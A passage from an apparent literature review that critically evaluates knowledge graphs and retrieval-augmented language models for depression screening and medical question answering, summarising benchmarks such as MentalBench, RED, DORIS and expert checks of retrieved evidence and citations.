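A psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist helped Song, Kang and colleagues (2026) build MentalKG, the graph in *MentalBench*, by hand. It covers 23 disorders and 84 symptoms. Each disorder's node stores the minimum number of symptoms, the required duration and any mandatory symptoms, so the graph can represent a rule such as "at least five of nine symptoms", which a single triple can't. Another 87 nodes describe how to tell one disorder from a similar one.

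Song and colleagues used the graph to write a test. They drew 1,650 clinical profiles from it, gave each profile five different patient identities, and had three language models write up every one, for a total of 24,750 invented cases. Each case has four possible diagnoses, and a model scores only if it picks exactly the right set. The cases come in four kinds:

| Model | Complete medical summary | Patient's own account, with gaps | Two diagnoses fit | Only one diagnosis fits |
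|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94.4% | 90.4% | 22.5% | 70.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.3% | 91.2% | 15.0% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.9% | 88.2% | 35.2% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.2% | 83.1% | 48.0% | 27.4% |

The cases in the last two columns involve disorders with overlapping symptoms, and the models could choose more than one diagnosis. The commercial models tended to choose one diagnosis even when the evidence fitted two, while the open models tended to keep a second diagnosis after the case had ruled it out. When Song and colleagues told the models to choose only one answer, they all did well on the cases in the last column.

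This suggests that the models mostly knew the criteria but had trouble judging how much they could conclude from the evidence, as the models did in Presacan and colleagues' study of Romanian hospital notes. A graph of diagnostic rules might not fix that, and MentalBench doesn't test whether it would, because the models never saw the graph in the main experiments. Adding the rules to the prompt would be a poor test because the cases were written from the same rules. A fair test would need cases from another source.

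The 90% scores on patients' own accounts also need careful interpretation. Song and colleagues deliberately built those cases to fall below the DSM thresholds while leaving enough evidence to pick out the best of four diagnoses, and the options don't include "not enough information". A model therefore gets full marks for naming a disorder whose criteria the patient doesn't meet, which would be an unsupported inference in a real report. Every invented patient also has a disorder, so the test doesn't measure false alarms.

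### With and without the graph

*AttentionDep* (Ibrahimov, Anwar and colleagues, 2025) provides the cleanest comparison, using a trained network that classifies Reddit posts into four levels of depression. GPT-4o-mini extracted much of the classifier's knowledge graph from Wikipedia pages on mental disorders. For each post, the system retrieves the triples from the Wikipedia sentences most similar to it, and the network uses them to determine which pairs of words in the post get the most weight.

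Ibrahimov and colleagues trained the network with and without the graph, five times each. Adding the graph raised graded F1 from 0.760 to 0.795 on the four-level set and from 0.788 to 0.805 on a three-level set. Graded F1 counts a rating that is too high as a false positive and one that is too low as a false negative, and it gives higher scores than plain accuracy. The four-level scores convert to accuracies of roughly 61% without the graph and 66% with it.

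That is a real gain, but it did little to reduce false alarms. By the same conversion, the share of posts rated too low fell from about 19% to 15%, while the share rated too high fell only from 20% to 19%. The set also isn't typical of a screened population, since only 30% of its posts carry the lowest label.

The gain from adding a graph depended on how the network used it. When Ibrahimov and colleagues attached the numbers representing the graph to those representing the post, the score on the four-level set was 0.764, hardly better than with no graph. The full version also has an extra layer for matching words to the graph, so some of its gain may come from the larger network rather than the graph's content. Training the same network with a scrambled graph, or one about an unrelated subject such as gardening, would show how much of the gain comes from clinical knowledge.

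### How graphs go wrong

A graph can be incomplete without anyone noticing. The software for MHGraphBench created false statements by swapping one entity in a true triple and checking that the new triple wasn't in the graph. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a statement missing from the graph may still be true. Their 42 disorders include separate nodes for major depressive disorder, unipolar depression, endogenous depression and neurotic depression, although these names overlap heavily. If a symptom is linked to only one of them, the benchmark can mark it as false for the others.

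This may explain why the 15 models averaged only 52.7%, and GPT-5.1 only 58.1%, on the 93 questions about links between disorders and phenotypes, nearly all of them yes-or-no. In MentalBench, GPT-5.1 diagnosed 94% of the complete medical summaries correctly, which is hard to do without knowing the symptoms. With so few questions the score is imprecise, but it may be due as much to the answer key as to the model. A screening system that took PrimeKG's list of symptoms as complete might likewise dismiss a real symptom because the graph has no link for it.

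An edge between an exposure and a disorder may record only that researchers found the two together. *Knowledge graph and its application in the study of neurological and mental disorders* (2025), a review, describes how Scott and colleagues searched a graph built from the medical literature for the shortest paths between depression and Alzheimer's disease, and used them to select causal factors. A short path can suggest a cause worth studying, but it doesn't establish one. The filter for *AttentionDep*'s graph makes it more likely that an association will be mistaken for a cause, because it keeps a triple only if its relation looks causal and plausible.

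In screening, the more common danger is that a system treats an association as a diagnostic criterion. Unemployment is more common among depressed people, so a graph can reasonably link the two, but unemployment isn't one of the nine DSM symptoms of depression. A system that counts "I lost the job" towards a diagnosis because of that link will flag many people who are just unhappy about losing a job.

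Graphs that language models extract contain errors. For *AttentionDep*, GPT-4o-mini extracted 41,676 triples from 10,559 Wikipedia sentences. After filtering, the graph had 6,433 triples, including some from an older general-purpose dataset, so at most about 15% of the extracted triples remained. A language model did the filtering, mainly for relevance to mental health. People then merged different wordings of the same relation, such as "causes" and "cause_to". Ibrahimov and colleagues don't report how many of the final triples match the source sentences.

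Small error rates matter because a system uses many triples at once. If 95% of a graph's triples are right and the errors are independent, a path of two links is right about 90% of the time, and a prompt with 20 triples has a 64% chance of containing at least one error. The psychiatrist who checked MentalKG presumably removed many errors, but checking by hand is slow, and the graph covers only 23 disorders.

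Slow checking also makes updating slow. Liu and colleagues had to remove the outdated term "multiple personality disorder" from their list by hand, and "neurotic depression", also outdated, is still there. Software that predicts missing links may not be enough to keep a graph current. The same review describes a test by Pu and colleagues on 20 successive snapshots of a graph about Alzheimer's disease, in which prediction became harder over time because the graph gained nodes faster than links, leaving less to predict from.

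### A graph that learns from posts

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Discovery*, try to solve the updating problem by expanding the graph with information from social media. A language model judges whether posts show depression and at the same time extracts entities from them. The method uses the graph to weight those entities and so improve the judgement. New entities, relations and entity types are then added to the graph under expert supervision, and the cycle repeats. A conference paper with the same main title describes a version that trains detection and graph-building together.

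According to the abstract, the loop improved accuracy, and experts confirmed that it had found clinically meaningful symptoms, accompanying disorders and social triggers. The abstract gives no accuracy figures, with or without the loop. It also doesn't give the number of proposed additions the experts rejected, which would be the most useful number for judging the method.

Such a loop could confirm its own mistakes. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 new posts mention night shifts, and that night workers are no more likely to be depressed than anyone else. A program that flags 20% of all posts flags 10 of those 50. Now suppose a chance pattern in the early data adds the link "night work, is a trigger of, depression" to the graph, and the program starts flagging 20 of the 50. If the next round counts these flags as cases of depression, posts about night shifts will seem twice as likely as other posts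 to come from depressed people, and the false link will look well supported.

Whether this happens depends mostly on where the labels come from. If people assign the labels for each round without the program's help, the program can't create its own evidence in this way, but it can still learn the quirks of those labels. For example, if "depressed" means that a post appeared in a particular forum, the graph may gradually fill with whatever that forum's members like to discuss.

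Expert supervision helps less than it seems to, because experts reading a list of proposed links can reject absurd ones but can't test whether plausible ones hold for the people being screened. Most experts would probably accept "night work is a trigger of depression", for example, but testing it would require comparing night workers with day workers.

For a direct test, researchers could keep a copy of the graph from before the loop started, then run the program with the old and new graphs on people whose diagnoses come from interviews and whose posts never fed the graph. If the new graph raised sensitivity but lowered specificity, the program would be finding more depression partly by counting more things as signs of it. Recording which links came from posts would let researchers remove them later.

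## Experiments that retrieve the person's own words

A person's earlier words can supply facts about them that retrieved clinical knowledge can't. They may have mentioned how they sleep somewhere in hundreds of posts or an interview of fifty exchanges. Several systems therefore reverse the search, using the symptom as the query and the person's own words as the corpus.

Of the designs covered so far, this one should limit unsupported inferences the most. Each claim about the person comes with a passage in their own words that a clinician can look up. If the search finds nothing about appetite, the system can report that instead of guessing. One weakness is that a search for "sadness" in the house-call post would return the sentence about the husband.

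### Filling in a questionnaire from Reddit posts

In *Are LLMs effective psychological assessors?*, Ravenda, Bahrainian and colleagues (2025) had language models fill in the Beck Depression Inventory-II for Reddit users. The questionnaire has 21 items, each with four statements of rising severity that score 0 to 3. For each item, the system retrieved the user's posts closest in meaning to the four statements, typically between 9 and 20 posts, and a model used those posts to pick a score.

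The users had filled in the questionnaire themselves, so the model's answers can be compared with theirs. The best setup matched 42% of the answers exactly, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. A combination of three setups put 37 of 70 users in the correct severity band out of four, while always answering "mild" would have been right for 23. The estimated totals were off by an average of about 10 points out of 63.

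Results from a smaller group of 20 users look better but are less reliable. Ravenda and colleagues tried six models, two prompts and ten embedding models on this group, and the best result from so many combinations will be partly due to luck. Two setups that got the band right for 55% of these users did so for 41% of the group of 70.

Retrieval worked better than giving the model as many posts as would fit in its prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the band right for 33 of the 70 users with retrieval and 22 without. For the 20 users, GPT-4o-mini got 11 right with retrieval and 7 without.

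In another test, closer to screening, Ravenda and colleagues used data from 401 Reddit users, 52 of them labelled as depressed. They removed "depression" and related terms from posts in which users diagnosed themselves. They then either asked GPT-4o-mini directly whether a user was depressed or had it answer the items of a questionnaire and applied the usual cut-off. The specificities below are calculated from the precision and recall they report, and the last column applies them to a population in which 5% of people are depressed.

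| What the model answered | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 74% | 77% | 14% |
| Beck inventory | 76% | 84% | 20% |
| PHQ-9 | 45% | 97% | 44% |
| Three questionnaires combined | 69% | 91% | 28% |

The PHQ-9 version produced far fewer false alarms but missed more than half of the depressed users. Ravenda and colleagues say their method tends to be conservative when it finds too little evidence. Items without supporting posts score low, so few users reach the cut-off of 10. The test also can't separate the effect of retrieval from that of the questionnaire.

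### Searching an interview

*Explainable Depression Detection in Clinical Interviews with Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents RED, a system built for the DAIC-WOZ interviews. A model first writes a short profile of the participant from the transcript and uses it to rewrite eight standard queries, one for each PHQ-8 item. The system then retrieves one passage at a time, and after each one a model judges whether there is enough evidence to stop.

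RED then uses a second source, COKE, a knowledge graph of how people tend to think, feel and act in social situations. A model extracts events from the retrieved passages, and the system adds the two most similar entries from COKE. Finally, the model scores the eight items again and sums the scores.

The main test used 35 interviews, 12 of them with people whose questionnaire answers put them in the depressed group. The measure was macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the depressed and non-depressed groups. A bare prompt with the whole transcript scored 78.9, plain retrieval 84.4, the best trained neural network 87.8, and the full RED system 90.0. With so few interviews, the gap between the bare prompt and full RED is only about four people. The class scores are consistent with seven errors for the bare prompt and about three for RED.

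Removing parts of RED gives a mixed picture:

- **Tailored queries.** They scored the same as plain queries on the 35 interviews. On a larger set of 142, they gained 0.15 points with GPT-4o and lost 2.2 with GPT-4o-mini.
- **Social knowledge.** Adding it took the score from 84.4 to 90.0, but Zhang, Gao and colleagues lowered the cut-off for depression from 10 to 8 in the same step. They give no score for either change alone.

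The final prompt also encourages inferences that retrieval should prevent. It instructs the model to analyse each life event by "thinking expansively about its potential psychological impact" and to look for "unconscious patterns or secondary effects". A participant who mentions a divorce could receive points for self-doubt they never expressed.

*SpeechT-RAG* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same interviews but retrieves other people's labelled interviews as examples, so its disappointing results for text are not evidence against RED. Adding one example chosen by its wording raised the F1 of one version of Llama 3 from 0.52 to 0.63 and lowered that of another from 0.53 to 0.46. With two examples, both versions scored about 0.30. If F1 refers to the depressed group, a program that called everyone depressed would score 0.51.

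The alternative chooses examples by speech timing. Software measures the intervals between acoustic events, such as the vocal folds starting to vibrate, and writes the statistics into the prompt as text. With four examples, the two versions reached 0.65 and 0.69, close to the 0.70 of the best of the trained speech models the paper cites. The timing adds new information about the person and can support a label, but it can't support a statement about a symptom, because an interval of 0.08 seconds doesn't show that someone feels guilty or sleeps badly.

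### Marking posts and summarising mood

*Depression Detection on Social Media with Large Language Models* (Lan, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes DORIS, a system that uses a language model as an annotator and a conventional classifier to make the final judgement. The details and figures here come from an earlier version of the paper (Lan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), which used GPT-3.5.

The system selects the posts closest to descriptions of the nine DSM-5 symptoms, and the model marks which symptoms each one shows. The system averages these marks over all of a user's posts, giving one number per symptom. The model also receives the user's most emotional posts with their dates and summarises the "mood course" they suggest. A classifier made of decision trees combines the symptom numbers, the mood summary and a general representation of the user's posts.

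The data had a realistic share of cases, with 1,000 depressed users among 20,000. In the test set of about 4,000 users, DORIS flagged roughly 208, of whom 158 were depressed. ChatGPT, asked directly, flagged about 1,600, of whom 142 were depressed. Part of that difference comes from training, since DORIS's classifier had learned from labelled data in which one user in twenty was depressed and ChatGPT had not. Removing the symptom marks lowered the area under the precision-recall curve (a summary of precision across all cut-offs) the most, from 0.813 to 0.774. Removing the mood course lowered it to 0.793.

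The explanations are weaker than the classifier's verdicts. The prompt gives the language model the verdict and asks for an explanation of it, so the explanation is unlikely to contradict the verdict. In the one printed example, the marked posts show agitation on 30 April, low mood on 8 May, weight loss on 10 July and low mood on 22 July. The explanation calls this a "persistently depressed mood" and says it warrants a diagnosis. The quotations are genuine, but they don't support that conclusion, because the DSM requires five symptoms within the same two weeks and the printed posts show three symptoms over twelve weeks.

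### Quotations that don't support the score

*From Relevant Posts to Attributable Spans* (Manduru and Domeniconi, 2026) checked what several retrieval methods returned against BDI-Sen, a set of sentences from the same Reddit users that annotators had marked for symptoms. Only about 10% of the posts that Ravenda and colleagues' method retrieved contained a sentence marked as evidence. The true share is probably higher, because the annotators saw only a selection of sentences. One retrieved post, which reassures somebody else that they are not worthless, came up because it resembles the questionnaire's statement "I do not feel I am worthless".

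Manduru and Domeniconi replaced the similarity search with a model that reads each post and copies out the shortest first-person phrase expressing a symptom. Software then discards any phrase that doesn't appear word for word in the post, which rules out invented quotations. This method raised the share of retained posts with marked evidence to 17% and found slightly more of the marked posts.

A model can quote a user exactly and still be wrong to treat the quotation as evidence of that user's symptoms. The model took "Punished for our sins", from a discussion of theology, as evidence of feelings of punishment. When a user who works at a mental-health clinic wrote of the children there that "they get really violent", the model took this as evidence of the user's own agitation. Adding a step in which the model checks whether the evidence describes the user raised exact agreement with people's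 answers by one or two points in two groups of users and lowered it by less than a point in a third.

The number of phrases shown to the model also affects its scores. Across three groups of users, the number of phrases found for a symptom had almost no correlation with how severe the person had rated it (0.02 to 0.03). Someone who complains of tiredness in ten posts may simply post a lot. But when the model saw all the phrases, their number correlated at about 0.5 with the score it gave. Keeping only a few representative phrases, usually one or two, raised exact agreement by 2 to 7 points.

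None of these experiments directly measures whether a quotation justifies a score of 3 rather than 1. For interviews, Zhang, Gao and colleagues come nearest, by comparing the model's evidence with the passages that human annotators had marked as important for judging depression. Without retrieval, 30% of the model's evidence matched those passages. With tailored queries and ten retrieved passages, 87% matched, and the evidence covered 80% of what the annotators had marked. This tests whether a passage is relevant, but a relevant passage can still accompany the wrong score. In their case study, RED gave the participant the right label with only four of the eight item scores correct.

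*Dep-LLM* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a less informative measure, which rates each of a model's reasons by how certain the model was of each next word while writing it. A stock phrase such as "the participant reports feeling tired" would score well whether or not the participant had reported it.

Ye, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *A Multi-Agent Audit Framework for High-Stakes Reasoning*, count cases with unsupported symptoms, fabricated evidence or unjustified severity. They report these problems in 29.7% of cases with a direct prompt and 7.6% with a system that retrieves clinical criteria and then checks its reasoning against the interview. This is the right thing to count, but they had only 37 test interviews and don't explain who did the counting. The error figures beside those rates also appear to belong to two different models, so the rates may not be comparable.

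### Symptoms that never come up

Manduru and Domeniconi studied two groups of 70 and 79 users, who each had roughly 400 posts or more, and found a usable phrase for only 64% of the questionnaire items. In their main test, they left the other items blank, as a clinician might before asking the person.

To compare their system with earlier ones, they also scored every blank as 0, which assumes that people did not have the symptoms they never mentioned. In the group of 79, the system then put only 16 users in the right severity band, while Ravenda and colleagues' method, run with the same model, got 41 right. This looser method tended to score symptoms too high, and the excess points may have made up for symptoms that people never mentioned. An evaluation that checks only totals can therefore give a higher score to a system that uses worse evidence.

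RED has the same difficulty, since the interviews rarely cover appetite or restlessness. Lowering the cut-off from 10 to 8 amounts to assuming that everyone has about two points of unmentioned symptoms. This helps identify depressed people who weren't asked about their appetite, but it also flags people whose true total is 8 or 9.

### Questions that give the answer away

In DAIC-WOZ, an animated interviewer called Ellie asks the questions, and a person in another room operates her. According to *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (2026), Ellie has a fixed set of 191 prompts. The operator can follow up on what a participant says, so a question about treatment may be a sign that the participant has just mentioned a diagnosis. In the paper *DAIC-WOZ*, Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) suspected that this inflates published results, because a classifier can learn to recognise the questions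 that depressed people tend to get.

*When Consistency Becomes Bias* extends the test to three sets of interviews and reports that models trained on the interviewer's turns alone often score well. Some later systems control for this. Ye and colleagues delete everything the interviewer says, and they cite macro F1 scores of 0.72 and 0.85 for two earlier models trained only on participants' words. RED keeps both sides of the conversation, so its score of 0.90 isn't directly comparable. RED wasn't trained on the interviews, so it can't have learned the pattern the way a classifier would, but a retrieved exchange about a diagnosis still reveals the answer. The participant in RED's case study had an earlier diagnosis of depression.

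Deleting the interviewer's questions makes some answers, such as "not really", impossible to interpret. An experiment that keeps the questions should also run the same system on the interviewer's turns alone, because any accuracy it reaches that way doesn't come from the participant's words.

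## Expert checks of retrieved evidence and generated answers

Most of the mental-health experiments scored labels, and the few that examined explanations had small samples or did not report who checked them. In general medicine, clinicians have checked retrieved passages and generated answers statement by statement. These checks are the most direct evidence on whether retrieval reduces unsupported statements, although the models mostly answered medical questions and did not screen anyone.

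### What an expert can check

Suppose a model reads the invented post about three hours' sleep and writes, citing the DSM-5, "The writer has had insomnia for two weeks, a symptom of depression." Raters could check that sentence in several ways.

| Check | Question | Result for this sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval quality | Did the search return the passages that a good answer needs? | Only in part, if the rule about past mania is missing |
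| Citation correctness | Does the cited passage support the claim beside it? | Yes for insomnia as a symptom, no for the two weeks |
| Faithfulness | Does the answer stay within the evidence? | No, because nothing shows how long the writer has slept badly |
| Factuality | Is the statement true? | Nobody can tell without asking the writer |

*Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reviews 157 studies of retrieval systems in health care. Only 47 of the studies evaluated the retrieved material separately from the final output. Twelve checked whether citations were correct, and 116 did not check at all whether the evidence supported the output. Of the 94 studies with human raters, 26 reported how well the raters agreed. Only six of the 27 studies that retrieved from a graph evaluated the graph's quality, so gaps and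 errors like those found in psychiatric graphs would usually go unnoticed.

In *RAG-X*, Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang (2026) recorded whether the search had found the answer to each medical question and whether the model's response kept to the retrieved text. In 33.9% of responses, which they call lucky guesses, the search had missed the answer but the response still scored highly for keeping to the text. They also found a 14% gap between the system's accuracy and the share of its answers that rested on evidence the search had found. These figures are approximate because a language model judged how closely the responses kept to the text.

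### Eighteen experts and 200 questions

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), medical experts checked every stage, from the search to the answer. The figures here come from the revised version of 4 December 2026 and differ from those in the 2025 version.

Kim and colleagues surveyed 35 published medical retrieval systems and built a typical one. It searched tens of millions of texts, including PubMed articles, Wikipedia, textbooks and clinical guidelines, and put the 16 closest passages in the prompt. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, each answered 200 questions with and without retrieval, which produced 800 answers. Half of the questions came from patients on an online consultation service, and the other half were case descriptions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

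The experts worked from a list of 1,924 facts that adequate answers must contain, nearly ten per question. For example, an adequate answer to "Is poison ivy contagious?" must say that the rash does not spread from person to person. Physicians had already listed such facts for the patients' questions. For the exam questions, GPT-4o extracted them from expert-written explanations, and a medical student who checked seven questions agreed with about 81% of its choices.

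The 18 experts made 80,482 judgements. Nine medical students compared the passages and citations with the list of required facts. Nine residents and clinical fellows judged whether each statement in the answers was true and whether each required fact appeared. They didn't know which model had written an answer or whether it had used retrieval, and the team removed the reference lists to make this harder to guess. The experts' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.76 on whether a passage contained a required fact but only 0.51 on whether a statement was true.

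### What the search found and what the models cited

Only 21.8% of the 16 passages retrieved for each question were relevant, meaning they contained at least one required fact. For 31% of the questions, none of the passages were relevant. Together, the 16 passages covered 40.7% of the required facts.

The search did worse on case descriptions than on patients' questions. For case descriptions, 15.5% of passages were relevant and 37% of searches found nothing useful, compared with 28.1% and 25% for patients' questions. A case description lists someone's complaints and test results, but an adequate answer may depend on what separates one diagnosis from another, which the description doesn't mention. A similarity search therefore returns texts on the same topic that lack the necessary fact. Social-media posts and interviews are more like case descriptions than like questions, so the results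 for case descriptions are probably the better guide to screening with a similar corpus. The two sets of required facts came from different sources, which may explain part of the gap.

The models then made poor use of what the search had found. Of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited, 41.3% were relevant, as were 43.0% of those Llama cited. GPT-4o cited about half of the relevant passages it had, and Llama about a quarter. 11.1% of GPT-4o's references and 34.5% of Llama's matched no retrieved passage. The team looked for a sample of these unmatched references and couldn't confirm that 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's existed.

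Irrelevant citations matter because readers trust them. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that physicians' resistance to a wrong answer fell from 92% to 34.8% when the answer appeared to be supported by citations. But Kim and colleagues' measure of relevance only partly tests whether citations are correct. It shows whether a passage contains a required fact, but not whether the passage supports the statement beside the citation, so a passage that supports a true but inessential remark could count as irrelevant.

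### How retrieval changed the answers

Retrieval made the answers slightly worse. The share of GPT-4o's answers with no factual error fell from 68.0% to 62.0%, and Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. The share of answers containing every required fact fell by 2.5 percentage points for GPT-4o and 2.0 for Llama. GPT-4o's six-point drop is a net change of 12 answers out of 200, and the experts agreed only moderately on what was true, so its size is uncertain. Still, the results make the large improvement that proponents expect unlikely.

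These percentages look low because a single false statement is enough to fail an answer, and each answer had about 20 checkable statements. If 2% of statements were false and the errors were independent, a third of the answers would contain at least one error. A screening explanation that makes a claim about each of nine symptoms has the same problem on a smaller scale.

Retrieved passages can mislead a model. GPT-4o's answer gave 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen, citing a study that used that dose to measure how the body processes the drug but didn't examine which dose was safe. For the question about poison ivy, the search returned passages about Poison Ivy, the comic-book character, and Llama's answer included some of that material. Nobody had planted these passages to mislead the models, as researchers do in harsher tests. Llama's statements were true in 94.0% of cases when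 they cited a relevant passage and 85.3% when they cited an irrelevant one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 97.1% and 95.2%.

Retrieval also led the models to omit information. Kim and colleagues grouped the required facts by what had happened to their evidence and compared how completely each model covered the same facts with and without retrieval.

| Evidence for the required fact | GPT-4o without retrieval | GPT-4o with retrieval | Llama without retrieval | Llama with retrieval |
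|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7% | 66.8% | 51.9% | 57.1% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2% | 58.8% | 52.0% | 50.7% |
| Not retrieved | 58.1% | 56.4% | 46.7% | 39.4% |

The first two rows partly reflect how the groups were formed. A model that mentions a fact is more likely to cite a source for it, so the cited group would look better even if the passages had no effect. The last row doesn't have this problem because it covers facts the search missed, and the search ran before either model wrote anything. Llama covered 46.7% of those facts from memory but only 39.4% when given 16 passages that didn't contain them. It seems to have limited its answers to what the passages contained.

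Gilson, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Large Language Models with Domain-specific Retrieval Augment Generation*, had earlier found a similar trade-off in answers to patients' questions about eye conditions. With retrieval, clinicians' ratings for evidence rose from 1.85 to 2.49 on a five-point scale, while their ratings for accuracy fell from 3.52 to 3.23.

### Rewriting the query and filtering the evidence

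Kim and colleagues then tried to fix both weak points. To improve the search, they had the model answer the question without retrieval and used that answer, including its reasoning, as the search query. This adds clinical terms that the original question may lack.

To remove irrelevant passages, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 3,200 passages that the experts had judged, training it to answer "yes" or "no" for each new one. This filter checked the 256 closest passages and, in the main tests, passed at most 32 to the model. If it rejected all of them, the model answered without retrieval. The filter's F1 score against the experts' judgements was only 0.62, though GPT-4o scored 0.44 on the same task without fine-tuning.

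They tested nine models on 2,374 medical exam questions from five sets. Four of the models also answered 1,278 case puzzles from the JAMA medical journals. The table gives each model's accuracy without retrieval and the change in percentage points with the ordinary and repaired versions.

| Model | Exam questions, no retrieval | Ordinary | Repaired | JAMA cases, no retrieval | Ordinary | Repaired |
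|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9% | +2.1 | +6.6 | 55.1% | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0% | +0.7 | +2.6 | 65.5% | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2% | −0.3 | +3.1 | | | |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.4% | −1.1 | +0.6 | | | |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1% | −1.4 | +1.3 | | | |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | +0.2 | +0.5 | 73.2% | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3% | −0.7 | +1.5 | | | |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2% | −2.0 | −1.0 | | | |
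| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | −2.6 | −1.0 | 85.4% | −5.0 | −1.0 |

The repaired version beat ordinary retrieval for every model, and the weakest model gained most. For the two strongest models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.4, it only reduced the harm from retrieval. GPT-5.4's remaining loss on the exam questions could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.3 to +0.3). Medical specialisation made little difference, since MedGemma, a Google model adapted to medicine, behaved much like general models of similar accuracy.

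The earlier calculation of when retrieval helps depended on whether stronger models are better at ignoring unhelpful passages. GPT-5.4 was right on 85.4% of the JAMA cases without retrieval, and its accuracy was 5.0 points lower with ordinary retrieval. At least 6% of its correct answers must therefore have turned wrong, and more if retrieval also corrected some mistakes. This is no better than the 6% or 7% that Gupta and colleagues measured for four weaker models on messages to Wysa. So the harm did not shrink as the models improved, but retrieval had fewer errors left to correct. Stronger models than GPT-5.4 now exist, and they probably have even less to gain from textbooks and journal abstracts.

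For Llama-3.1-8B, filtering alone added 3.9 points on the exam questions and query rewriting alone added 4.8. Together they added 6.6, so they correct some of the same errors.

The evidence was still unreliable after accuracy improved. Experts reviewed a sample of Llama's answers to JAMA cases and found that 36.3% of the passages it cited with repaired retrieval were irrelevant. The share of true statements was 88.8% without retrieval, 87.4% with ordinary retrieval and 91.1% with repaired retrieval, but with only 45 cases these differences could be due to chance.

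Query rewriting also has its own weakness, because the search follows the model's first guess. In one child's case, the model first suspected parvovirus, so the search returned material on parvovirus and nothing on ehrlichiosis, the tick-borne infection the child had. A screening system that used this method could make the same mistake. If the model's first answer to a post about sleeplessness were "depression", the search would favour passages on depression over the passage on mania that might correct that answer.

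### Why a pooled result favours retrieval

*A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 meta-analysis that found a pooled odds ratio of 1.35 in favour of retrieval in biomedical tasks (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.53). The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Multiplying these odds by 1.35 would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 57%, or from 85% to 88%.

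Kim and colleagues' results on exam questions can also be expressed as odds ratios. For Llama-3.1-8B, the odds ratio was about 1.09 with ordinary retrieval and 1.31 with the repaired version. For GPT-5.4 with ordinary retrieval, it was 0.84. The pooled odds ratio is therefore close to their result for the weakest model with the best search. The interval of 1.19 to 1.53 describes the average effect across studies, so some individual systems can do harm even when the average effect is positive.

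The strength of the models explains part of the disagreement, because the meta-analysis came out before GPT-5.4. The rest probably comes from what the system searches and what the questions test. Vollmer and colleagues' own experiment is the best example of a setting that suits retrieval. They wrote 50 questions about a German guideline on mouth cancer and put them to five models, with and without retrieval from that guideline. Their system combined word matching with a search by meaning, re-ranked the results and put five passages in the prompt. According to the search logs, it found 92% of the needed material, while Kim and colleagues' search covered 40.7% of the required facts.

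Without retrieval, 42% of the answers contained invented or false content, compared with 4% with retrieval. Accuracy rose by 0.64 points on a five-point scale. The gains were large for the weaker models and small or uncertain for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5, but invented content fell for every model, including the strong ones. Of the studies here, this one gives the strongest evidence that grounding reduces unsupported statements.

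The design favoured retrieval in two ways, though. The correct answers came from the same guideline that the system searched. Also, 39 of the 50 questions were about specific content in the guideline or the strength of its recommendations, and every model was told to give recommendation grades where possible. A model without the guideline was likely to make up some of these grades.

A language model scored the answers because the attempt to hide the use of retrieval from the human raters failed. Even with citations removed, three surgeons could tell with 98.5% accuracy whether an answer had used the guideline. Their scores also drifted between rounds, with one system's average rising from 3.80 in the first to 4.78 in the second. Kim and colleagues' raters may also have recognised some answers that used retrieval, but experts who expect retrieval to help would presumably have scored those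 answers higher, and the scores were lower with retrieval.

Other recent tests fit the same explanation:

- **Guidelines and small models.** Sivakumar and colleagues asked 59 questions about USPSTF guidelines. Llama-3.1-8B was right 35% of the time from memory, 54% with the whole document in its prompt and 71% with three retrieved passages. Two other small models also did best with retrieval. The scoring was lenient, since an answer counted as right if its wording was similar enough to the reference.
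- **Conclusions that depend on particular studies.** Ha, Favre and Portet (2026), in *MedMeta*, had models write the conclusions of 81 medical meta-analyses. Retrieval consistently beat working from memory, as one would expect when the answer depends on a specific set of trials.
- **Established knowledge.** *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026) describes a test of five open models on ten biomedical datasets, with four retrievers and four collections of texts. The benefit was weak throughout. The system didn't re-rank its results, and the scores show only how close the answers came to reference answers, so the test can't show whether retrieval made the answers better supported.

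Results can differ even on the same questions. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports that textbook passages significantly improved accuracy on MedQA, a set of licensing-exam questions. With Kim and colleagues' ordinary retrieval, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 67.2% to 63.6% on MedQA but rose from 52.8% to 62.0% on MedMCQA, another set of exam questions. Both repairs together raised its MedQA accuracy to 74.0%.

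*MAM-AI* (2026) describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations with doctors' scoring criteria, retrieval lowered the score by 0.01 for a model with 4 billion parameters and by 0.10 for one with 33 billion. But retrieval was decisive on individual questions when the collection held a local protocol or a dose that the model had not learned. A mental-health clinic's list of crisis contacts would be similar.

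### Medical questions and judgements about people

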